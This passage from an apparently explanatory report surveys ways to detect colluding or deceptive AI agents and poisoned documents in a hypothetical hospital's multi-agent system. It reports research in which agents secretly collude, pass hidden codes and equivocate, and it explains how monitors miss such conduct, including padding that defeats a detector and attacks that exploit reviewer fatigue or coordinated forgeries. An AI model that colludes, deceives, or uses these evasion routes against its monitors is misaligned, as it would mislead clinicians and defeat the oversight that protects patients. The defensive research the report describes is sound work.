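They trained their probes on committee discussions in 50 scenarios, where some agents had instructions to collude, and then tested them on other tasks. In one, agents played blackjack, and a player counting cards passed the count to a partner in code through ordinary table talk. A Claude Sonnet model reading the conversation caught only 11 of 20 cases of collusion, even after seeing examples of the discussions used to train the probes. With the best rule for each model, the probes reached an AUC of 99% or more on all four models tested. That is remarkable for a task the probes had never seen, but it somewhat overstates how well the method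 would work for the hospital, which would have to choose its rule before knowing which worked best.

The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had asked for. This matters because the text may show almost no sign of such collusion. In one of these settings, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes.

### An instruction to deceive or a decision to deceive

In the discussions Rose and colleagues used for training, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

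In their main task, a committee of three to eight agents talks for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In some committees, one or more agents receive a secret instruction to steer the vote to the other option without being noticed. In others, agents receive the same instruction with a note saying they have decided not to follow it. The researchers ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 episodes in which agents reviewed code. They scored the agents before the vote so that the detector could not use the outcome.

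| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Published probe, colluders against refusers | 46% |
| Probe trained on refusers as well, colluders against refusers | 100% |
| The same probe after the researchers removed the instruction from the text | 61% |
| Probe trained on agents free to join or refuse, instruction removed | 73% |
| Probes tested on agents whose goal was trained into the model, no instruction | 99.5% |

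The published probe could not tell colluders from refusers. The researchers' own version of AcMAS, a detector that looks for activations unlike those of normal agents, did hardly better, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe trained on refusers seemed to solve the problem, but it relied mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing.

The fourth row gives the best evidence that activations also contain an agent's decision about whether to collude. All the agents in that test had the same prompt and chose for themselves, so the prompt could not reveal who had joined. The probe's AUC of 73% is well above guessing but too low for a dependable alarm. When Mohsin and Rahman allowed one false alarm per hundred honest discussions, it caught 45% of the attempts to collude.

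Monitors that read only the conversation did far worse. At the same false-alarm rate, the best one caught 5%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote, so these monitors had little to detect.

The last row is the most relevant to a planted insider, because a supplier that wanted a dishonest adviser could train the secret goal into the model, leaving no instruction to find. The probes had learned only from instructed agents, yet they identified agents with a trained-in goal, even from messages written before any colluder had argued for that goal in public. The figure may overstate how well the probes would work elsewhere because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, the probes could have detected some other trace of the extra training. Honest suppliers also train their models, so the probes might flag those models too.

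A probe that detects instructions can still be useful. If one of the hospital's advisers has received a secret order to favour a drug, the hospital would want to know, even if the adviser refused. In 93% of cases, Mohsin and Rahman's live alarm went off as soon as the instruction arrived, again with one false alarm per hundred honest discussions. The hospital should respond by looking for whoever sent the instruction, because automatically cutting off the adviser would remove many agents that had behaved well.

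### Access to the model

A probe needs the activations, and normally only someone who runs the model can record them. The hospital could put probes in its coordinator if it ran the coordinator on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It could not put them in the heart adviser, which runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier could operate the probe and report the scores, but the hospital would have little reason to trust them if the supplier had planted the insider. Each model update would also require new tests and probably a new probe, because training can change what the activations mean.

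Rose and colleagues present probes as a complement to monitors that read the conversation. A hospital that can inspect only some of its agents would have to use both.

### Which detector suits which agent

The results below come from different tasks and measure different things, so they cannot rank the methods.

| | Graph detector | Trust score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | All messages, with senders and receivers | Each agent's first answers | Activations, so control of the model |
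| Main cost | Training on normal conversations, or on labelled attacks | People who know the right answers | Labelled examples and technical work for each model |
| Main assumption | Compromised agents are few and write differently | Accuracy on scored questions predicts honesty on the rest | Future deceivers resemble the training examples |
| Example result | BlindGuard: AUC of 60–94% | Abedini and colleagues: attacker's success cut from 22% to 3% with Qwen3-235B | Mohsin and Rahman: 45% of attempts caught at 1% false alarms |

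Detectors can lose accuracy against attackers who adapt to them, although BlindGuard's AUC hardly changed on average when Miao and colleagues tested this.

The hospital could apply a graph detector and trust scores to every adviser, including the suppliers' products, but it could use probes only on models it runs itself. A graph detector would be most useful against an outsider who takes over one adviser and makes it write strange messages. It would probably do little against a planted adviser that has argued for its owner's drug since it was installed, because the detector would have learned to treat that behaviour as normal. Trust scores would catch an adviser that is often wrong, whatever the reason, but not one that lies only about its owner's drug.

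Timing limits all of them. *SoK* notes that a defence meant to prevent harm has to act before the harm becomes irreversible. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard score agents only after they have written something, which is early enough in a multi-round discussion. But the hospital's advisers often report only once, and the ordering agent may act a few seconds after the doctor accepts the recommendation. The system would therefore have to hold each order until the detector had finished.

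These detectors would probably all miss a forged guideline that all four advisers had read and accepted as true. Even a probe for deception would not detect it, because each adviser would be honestly reporting what it had read.

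## Checking the claims instead of the agents

A monitor could catch that guideline by checking the dose instead of the advisers. A wrong dose does the same harm whether it came from a lie, a mistake or a forgery, so the pharmacy should hold the order without waiting for anyone to establish intent.

Such a check provides little evidence of the adviser's intent, though. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) explain in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that accuracy and intent are independent.

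### Signs of lying in the wording

People are bad at spotting signs of lying in the text itself, though this would be the simplest check. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) found that police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than other people, and that people who were confident in their answers were no more accurate than those who were hesitant.

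Computer programs have appeared to do much better on some collections of honest and deceptive texts. Velutharambath and colleagues suspected these programs were picking up quirks in how researchers had gathered the texts. To test this, they built three collections totaling 2,803 texts, two in German and one in English. In the two later collections, each volunteer wrote one argument for a statement they believed and one for its opposite. The volunteers reported their beliefs before and after writing, because arguing for a position can change their minds.

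None of the usual cues, such as text length, references to oneself or negative emotion, had a statistically significant link with deception in any of the three collections. Some cues did in four older English collections, but the links were weak and inconsistent. For example, a standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was linked to honesty in two of the older collections and to deception in the other two.

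Programs that had done well on the older texts performed close to chance on the new ones. Language models up to the size of GPT-4o also performed close to chance, mostly judging the texts to be honest. In their explanations for wrong judgments, the models often treated factual correctness as a sign of sincerity. Newer models may read more carefully, but that won't help when a text contains no cue to deception.

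The volunteers were human and had little to lose by lying, so a language model that a supplier has trained to favour a drug might leave different traces in its wording. Still, the hospital has no good reason to build a monitor around such traces.

### When there is no fact to check

A different problem for fact-checking is that a deceiver may avoid stating facts. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without getting voted out. Groups of four to eight agents, all running on the model Llama 3.2, discussed their suspicions in meetings. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, 2.2% as false statements, and 0.7% as concealment. The rest did not fit a category.

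An impostor might admit it was near the scene but say it didn't really see what happened, which would leave a fact-checker with almost nothing to refute. The heart adviser could be just as vague by writing that "some concerns remain" about the rival's antibiotic in patients like this one.

The 91.2% figure is probably not typical of all agents. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, but they were based on language rather than intent, so some harmless vagueness may have been counted as deception. The experiment also used only one model. By contrast, the agent that reported target values in the game described earlier often lied outright, perhaps because it is hard to be vague when reporting a number.

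The hospital could require advisers to name the harm, its estimated frequency and the source whenever they object to a drug. An adviser could still lie, but it would have to state something the monitor could check. If it left out any of these details, the coordinator could give the objection no weight until someone had looked into it.

### Trusted references and arithmetic

Once the monitor has a specific claim, it can compare the claim with a source the hospital trusts, such as a national book of drug doses. The source may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. The monitor should report the last result separately, because a source that doesn't mention a claim doesn't support it. Sources are most likely to omit new drugs and rare interactions, where the doctor most needs advice.

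Other checks need no outside source. A report that recommends 500 mg twice a day and gives 500 mg as the daily maximum contradicts itself. Some inconsistencies are harder to notice. Suppose the heart adviser states that a drug disturbed the heart rhythm in 10% of patients with healthy kidneys, 30% of patients with kidney disease and 35% of all patients. Whatever the mix of patients, the overall figure must lie between 10% and 30%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

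An ordinary program can do this arithmetic, and instructions hidden in a document can't affect the calculation. However, a language model may have to extract the numbers from the text first, and an attacker could try to mislead that model. A consistency check also can't identify which number is wrong, and it will miss false numbers that a careful liar has made consistent with each other.

### Support from other documents

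When no trusted reference covers a claim, the monitor can ask whether other documents support it. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues divide this work among several agents. The first reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short, separate claims, each with its source. The second compares the claims without seeing the documents, and calculates a risk for each:

R = I × (1 − S).

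The support S is the share of claims from other documents on the same subject that agree with this claim. The influence I measures how much the final answer would change without the claim. The agent rejects any claim with R above 0.65. A third agent decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question or conflict with one another, and a fourth writes the answer using only the approved claims.

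Suppose the doctored guideline's dose has an influence of 0.8 and four other documents mention the dose. If none of them agrees, R is 0.8 and the agent rejects the claim. If one of the four is a second forgery, S is 0.25 and R falls to 0.6, so the claim passes even though three documents contradict it. The third agent might still detect the conflict.

Across five collections of test questions, the attacker's claim appeared in 27.5% of answers without a defence and 2.1% with this one. The 2.1% figure is less certain than it looks, because on a collection of scientific claims the rate ranged from 2% to 26.5% depending on the sample of questions.

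The system also refused to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. When it did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system, so it still answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. The undefended system got the other 47% wrong without any warning. A doctor might well prefer refusals to such errors, but would probably stop consulting a system that refused so often.

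Yu and colleagues also tried prompting a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious documents. This reduced the attacker's success rate only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes repeated the false claim after identifying a contradiction in its own reasoning. The hospital's monitor should therefore be able to withhold a doubtful claim from the coordinator instead of just attaching a warning to it.

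### Answering from each document separately

A single forged document can sway a model that reads ten documents together, especially if it contains an instruction to ignore the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each document separately, so that a forged document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

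For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose k′ of the documents are poisoned, and let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of votes that the genuine documents give to the leading answer and the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > k′,

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

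Free-text answers are harder to count, since "250 mg twice daily" and "250 mg every 12 hours" mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each answer and count each keyword once per answer. Their system then discards the rare keywords and prompts the model to answer from the common ones, without showing it the documents again.

In tests with no attack, Llama 2 7B answered 79% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly when it read all ten retrieved passages together, and 78% by majority vote. When one of the ten passages was malicious, the vote was certain to give the right answer for 69% of the questions, no matter what the attacker wrote.

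The keyword version guaranteed less, but did well against an actual attack. With one poisoned passage, the model Mistral 7B correctly answered 16% of short-answer questions without the defence and 72% with it. The guarantees disappeared when five of the ten passages were malicious. Calculating a guarantee also requires knowing the right answer, so researchers can use guarantees to compare methods, but a doctor can't use them to check whether the answer to a new question is safe.

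RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy on short questions, but later comparisons found larger losses. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with no attack under way, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points on questions that require facts from several documents. RobustRAG reads documents one at a time, which makes such questions harder. For example, to decide whether a patient can take an antibiotic, a model may need to combine a kidney guideline with a table of drug interactions.

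### Finding the largest group of consistent documents

A successor, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to choose documents. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe the procedure for up to about 20 documents:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone, and the system drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and decides whether they contradict each other. Ten documents make 45 pairs.
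3. The system finds the largest group of documents with no contradictions between them. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads that group together and writes the final answer.

Suppose that genuine documents never contradict one another, that every poisoned document contradicts every genuine one, and that the smaller model makes no mistakes. If fewer than half the documents are poisoned, the system keeps exactly the genuine ones. The genuine documents form a consistent group containing more than half the total. Any consistent group that includes a poisoned document can't include a genuine one, so it must be smaller.

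Real contradiction checkers make mistakes. Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and errors are rare enough, the chance of choosing a poisoned document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. Because this guarantee is for large numbers of documents, they also simulated groups of ten. They assumed that the checker wrongly reported a contradiction in 5% of pairs of genuine documents and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of including a poisoned document stayed near zero when up to about three of the ten were poisoned. But both the proof and the simulation treat errors as independent, whereas an attacker who finds one wording that gets past the checker can reuse it.

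The table shows the percentage of correct answers that GPT-4o-mini gave from ten documents when one of them contained a false statement.

| Questions and method | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, ordinary retrieval | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| Recent news, RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| Recent news, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| General questions, ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
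| General questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| General questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point when there was no attack, compared with about six for RobustRAG. The news figures come from only 100 questions, so small differences there mean little. The tests also did not focus on questions that need several documents. ReliabilityRAG would probably struggle with those too, because its first step could discard a document containing half the answer before the model combines it with another.

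An equivocal answer can also get past the contradiction checker. Shen and colleagues observed that the checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A". A forged guideline that leads the model to answer "250 mg or 500 mg" might therefore join the genuine ones.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises writing a separate answer for each document because it takes a lot of computation, and other methods avoid this step. In RAGSentinel, a small model reads the question with each document in turn, and the system measures how each document changes the model's internal activity. The system then subtracts the average change and discards the documents that are furthest from the rest. With one poisoned document among ten, the attacker succeeded on at most 11% of questions, but with four or more poisoned documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

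Without an attack, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, in one case from 86% to 72%. Quan and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it holds only if genuine documents outnumber poisoned ones and affect the small model in a clearly different way. The hospital could not confirm these conditions without already knowing which documents were poisoned.

### Ten guidelines, two of them poisoned

Suppose the retriever finds ten guidelines on the antibiotic for patients with kidney disease. Eight are genuine and recommend 250 mg twice a day, and two were forged by an attacker and recommend 500 mg. If the model reads each one correctly, the right dose wins the vote 8 to 2.

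The vote can also tolerate some mistakes. If the model misreads one genuine guideline as recommending 500 mg and finds no dose in another, the genuine guidelines split 6 to 1. That lead of five is still greater than two, so the final vote is 6 to 3.

Now suppose that six of the ten documents trace back to a single forgery: the forgery itself, a training handout based on it, two summaries that agents saved to shared memory and two leaflets that copied the handout. The vote is then 6 to 4 for the wrong dose. ReliabilityRAG also fails, because these six documents are the largest consistent group. In the tests of *Cordon-MAS*, about 63% of attacks got through the whole system when several forgeries supported one another.

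The monitor can correct this if the provenance record shows where the copies came from. Counting the six as one source changes the vote to 4 to 1 for the right dose. But the same rule applies to the four genuine documents. If they all took their dose from one national guideline, the vote is 1 to 1, and a pharmacist has to compare the two originals. The monitor can also miss copying that happened outside the hospital. The hospital's log can show that an agent wrote a summary from the forgery, but not that an outside publisher copied a dose without saying so.

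In practice, nobody knows how many of the ten guidelines are poisoned, but the margin shows how many would have to be for the winning dose to lose its lead among the genuine ones. It would take at least six in an 8 to 2 vote, but only two in a 6 to 4 vote. The coordinator should therefore show the doctor the margin and the number of separate sources along with the recommended dose.

### Where these checks fail

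A check based on agreement is biased against new facts. Suppose the drug regulator discovers a danger and halves the recommended dose to 125 mg. For a few weeks, one document gives the new dose and nine give the old one, so the check rejects a genuine warning. The new dose would also get a high risk score in *Cordon-MAS* because, like a lone forgery, it has a large influence and no support.

Telling the system to prefer the latest information would make it easier to attack. Yu and colleagues tested forgeries that claimed to correct earlier research, using five per question. On the collection of scientific claims, the false claim got into 26% of answers, even after the researchers added a check of each claim's plausibility against the model's existing knowledge. When a new claim about a serious danger is unsupported, someone should instead contact the regulator and keep the order on hold until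 there is a reply.

Experts may also disagree honestly. If six guidelines follow one medical society and four follow another, ReliabilityRAG would discard the four, and the doctor would see a consensus that doesn't exist. Sometimes guidelines only seem to contradict each other, as when one gives the dose for mild kidney disease and another the dose for severe disease. The monitor should pass both doses to the doctor with their sources and conditions, unless there is a reason beyond the vote to reject one.

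Misleading truths, like the posts in Hu and colleagues' experiment, pass all of these checks. The heart adviser's single trial is real, its numbers add up, and several journals may have reported it. For medical trials, the monitor could search a public register for every study of the drug and compare the list with the adviser's citations. That would reveal the five missing trials if someone had registered them, but most fields have no such register.

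Finally, the reference itself may be false. If the drug maker's employee changes the dose in the hospital's trusted tables, the monitor will approve the forged dose and flag every honest adviser who contradicts it. ReliabilityRAG has a similar risk because it favors highly ranked documents. In a version for 50 documents, an attacker who controlled the top-ranked document succeeded on about 22% of questions, compared with about 1% for the lowest-ranked. The hospital could keep a second reference from an unrelated publisher and have a pharmacist investigate whenever the two differ.

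## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Every check described so far will flag some honest messages, and the hospital has far more honest messages than deceptive ones, so even an accurate monitor can raise alarms that are nearly all false. The hospital should work out how many alarms to expect before deciding how sensitive to make the monitor, and test it under conditions close to daily use.

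### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hospital's agents answer 2,000 questions a day and exchange 50 messages over each, and that 10 of these 100,000 messages are deceptive. The monitor's detection rate, the share of deceptive messages it flags, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest messages it flags, is 1%. On an average day it catches 9.5 deceptive messages and flags about 1,000 honest ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

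9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching all 10 would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

People often judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to programs that look for computer break-ins, using the example of a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the fallacy persisted and that the field had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

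The same arithmetic takes a simpler form in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds that a message is deceptive × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

The ratio on the right depends on the monitor, and the odds before it depend on the hospital. A monitor in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of that test, so about 60% of the alarms were real. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, fewer than 0.2% of the alarms would be real. Monitors that check claims instead of agents have the same problem. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of the references in a set of papers were false, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

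The figure of 10 deceptive messages is invented. No hospital knows its real figure, so a hospital should repeat the calculation for several values. With 100 deceptive messages a day, about 9% of the alarms would be real.

False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. Hospitals have this problem with prescribing software. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector even if half its alarms were real, but based that guess on studies of power stations and factories, not computer security.

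### Adding a second check

The hospital could send every alarm to a second check and show a pharmacist only the messages that both checks flag. Suppose the second check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it confirms 8.55 of the 9.5 real alarms and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones. About 46% of the remaining alarms are then real, and the pharmacist has fewer than 20 to read each day.

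But a harmless message that triggers the first check may well trigger the second. If the second check also flags 30% of the first check's false alarms, 300 of them remain, and under 3% of the alarms that reach the pharmacist are real.

It doesn't take a very strong connection between the checks to do this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the probability that two checks fail on the same item as

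p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the checks' separate error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both error rates at 1%, independent checks would flag the same honest message once in 10,000 times. A correlation of 0.29 makes that 30 times in 10,000, which is the difference between 46% and 3%.

Correlations of this size are common among language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on 560 descriptions of dangerous actions that an agent might take, such as deleting a database. Two language models used as judges each missed 10.5% of the descriptions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

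These figures are for misses, and correlations between false alarms might differ. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Still, the results suggest that a second language model is a poor choice for confirming the first one's alarms.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

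9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. People often disagree about the sentences used, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figure may not apply to the hospital.

The hospital's checks should therefore fail for different reasons. If a language model finds the heart adviser's message suspicious, an ordinary program could look up the dose in the reference tables or check in the provenance record whether the cited page exists. Each check must also work well on its own. Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing and related cases they weren't written for, and a check that misses half of them adds little, however independent it is. Extra rules for those cases cut the rules' overall misses by about a fifth, but groups of three judges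 already stopped every additional action they caught.

Requiring both checks to agree lowers the detection rate in the example from 95% to 85.5%. If either check could raise an alarm alone, independent checks would catch 99.5% of the deceptive messages but also raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. The hospital might accept this second rule for a few critical messages, but not for all 100,000.

### Choosing a threshold

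Most monitors give each message a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the score is p, an accurate estimate of the probability that the message is deceptive. Reviewing the message is worthwhile if the expected harm of ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes this rule to Elkan and notes that each item can have its own threshold.

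If missing a deceptive routine message does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss on a prescription does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.1%. In the original example, an alarm from the first check has a 0.9% chance of being real, so a pharmacist should look at it if it concerns a prescription, but not if it concerns a routine message. Entries written to shared memory should probably have a low threshold too, since one false entry can affect many later patients.

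The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. A note to a pharmacist takes up a few minutes, but holding an urgent order can hurt the patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that almost completely blocked some orders and led to clinically important delays in treatment. Halting an entire agent is more disruptive still. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe for detecting calls in which an agent leaks information. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught most of the leaks. At a threshold strict enough to use for halting an agent, it caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

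The hospital also has to count false alarms in the unit that the alarm interrupts. If each of n honest messages has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-alarm rate of 5% per item becomes 40% for a task with ten items. In the hospital, each honest question involves 50 messages, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per message would interrupt about 40% of honest questions. The share would be lower if false alarms cluster on the same questions.

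### How many alarms people can review

At five minutes each, the 1,010 alarms in the first example would take 84 hours a day to review, the full-time work of more than ten pharmacists. The hospital has to choose thresholds that fit its staff. It can do this by multiplying each message's probability of deception by the harm a miss would cause, then reviewing the messages with the highest results.

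The monitor can use a lower threshold for high-stakes actions because there are few of them, so reviewers can handle the extra false alarms. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 daily messages are orders. A threshold that flags 5% of honest orders produces 25 false alarms a day, and a higher threshold that flags 0.01% of the other messages produces about 10. Reviewing all 35 takes about three hours.

Reviewing more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 actions, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each additional action, down to 20%. When the system sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions.

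Both figures are high because the actions were deliberately hard to judge and two-thirds of them were dangerous. The result also follows from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. But it shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, but when the policy sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

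Even rested people miss some things simply because they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers there than when they viewed the same cases in a session where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls this effect particularly stubborn. The hospital could similarly add known forgeries to the pharmacists' queue to measure how many they catch, provided no test order can reach a patient.

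### Setting the threshold on honest messages

Much of the research on detectors reports the AUC, which takes every threshold into account, but the hospital can use only thresholds that produce very few false alarms. Gao tested whether a probe on a small model would detect an agent carrying out an injected instruction, with ten attempts at each task. The probe had an AUC of 92%, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction.

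To choose a threshold, the hospital can score a sample of honest messages and set the threshold at the highest score among them. For this to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, with a probability of at most δ that the guarantee fails, the sample must contain at least

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent messages. A guarantee of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59. The hospital's target of 0.01% takes about 30,000. Messages about the same question are not independent, so if the hospital uses one per question, it needs 15 days of data.

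The sample must also contain only honest messages. At the assumed rate of deception, about three of 30,000 messages would be deceptive, and just one with a high score could raise the threshold enough for the monitor to miss others like it. Someone should therefore review the highest-scoring messages before the hospital sets the threshold.

The guarantee no longer holds when the messages change. In Gao's experiment, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19% to 20% on new tasks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) moved a simple detector to fields of work where agents used entirely different tools, and its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. The hospital should set the threshold again whenever a supplier replaces a model or an agent gets a new tool.

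### How to test the monitor

A test should begin by defining the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent. For the hospital, the harm might be a wrong dose reaching the pharmacy without a pharmacist having checked it. Counting how many agents repeat the wrong dose would be easier, but the repetition harms nobody if the order is never sent.

The definition has to state whether a request for human review counts as catching a dangerous action. In Yang's tests, one judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if such a request counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. If the hospital has no reviewer on duty at night, a request made then should count as a catch only if the system holds the order until morning.

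The hospital can then run the same attack under different conditions. With the doctored guideline, the test might look like this.

| Condition | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|
| One agent reads the guideline and answers | Whether dividing the work makes the attack more harmful |
| Seven agents, no monitor | How much harm there is to prevent |
| Seven agents with the monitor | How much of it the monitor prevents |
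| Seven agents with the monitor, shared memory turned off | How much the memory contributes |
| No attack, one honest adviser has new evidence and disagrees | How often the monitor flags honest dissent |
| No attack, monitor on and then off | What the monitor costs in accuracy and time |

The single agent should have the same documents and tools as the group. The hospital should try both its strongest and its weakest model as the single agent, because the choice of model reversed the result in the experiment with forged records. For attacks that need a group, such as collusion, the tester can instead block the private messages between the advisers.

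Each comparison should change only one thing. If the hospital turns off the shared memory and also switches to a newer model, it can't tell which change made the difference. The model can also change without the tester intending it. Yang requested a particular Claude model, but the service used a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. A tester should therefore record the version that answered, along with the settings, the contents of the knowledge store and the program that judged the outcome.

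Every test should include honest agents that disagree with the group, because a monitor may otherwise learn to flag disagreement. Miao and colleagues examined errors their detector BlindGuard made on a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in homework. It could flag an honest agent that did the calculation while the others discussed the situation, and it could miss malicious agents that added plausible remarks, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework.

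The choice of honest examples can greatly change the result. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary honest runs but 39% of honest runs that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of all runs were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms would be real if all the honest runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. The hospital should report the false-alarm rate for dissenters separately, so that many easy cases can't hide it.

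A tester can measure the detection rate on staged attacks and the false-alarm rate on honest messages, then calculate what share of alarms would be real at any base rate. The test therefore doesn't need to make deception as rare as it is in practice. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this calculation for a base rate of 8%. It requires that a monitor miss at most 25% of harmful cases and that at least 70% of its alarms be real, and none of the models it tested met both requirements. With few staged attacks, the measured detection rate is imprecise. If a monitor catches 19 of 20, its measured rate is 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

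The attacks should come from more than one source. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another, where all did about as well as guessing. One had an AUC of 99.6% when trained on the second collection instead. The detectors had apparently learned signs of how researchers produced the data. In the first collection, for example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless runs used for training and under 5% of the attacked ones.

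AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge an agent's actions and needs no training examples, did much better on the second collection, with an AUC of 93%. Even so, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and an attack rate of 2%, only 32% of its alarms would be real on the second collection and 5% on the first.

Some attacks should also target the monitor. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the injected text, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool the agents, and a full test would have to.

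Finally, the tester should report the system's usefulness separately from its security, because a monitor that blocked every order would prevent every wrong dose. The report should give the share of ordinary questions that the system answers correctly, the number of honest orders that the monitor holds and the length of the delays. A single score combining these with the detection rate would hide the difference between a good monitor and one that blocks nearly everything.

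### What published evaluations leave out

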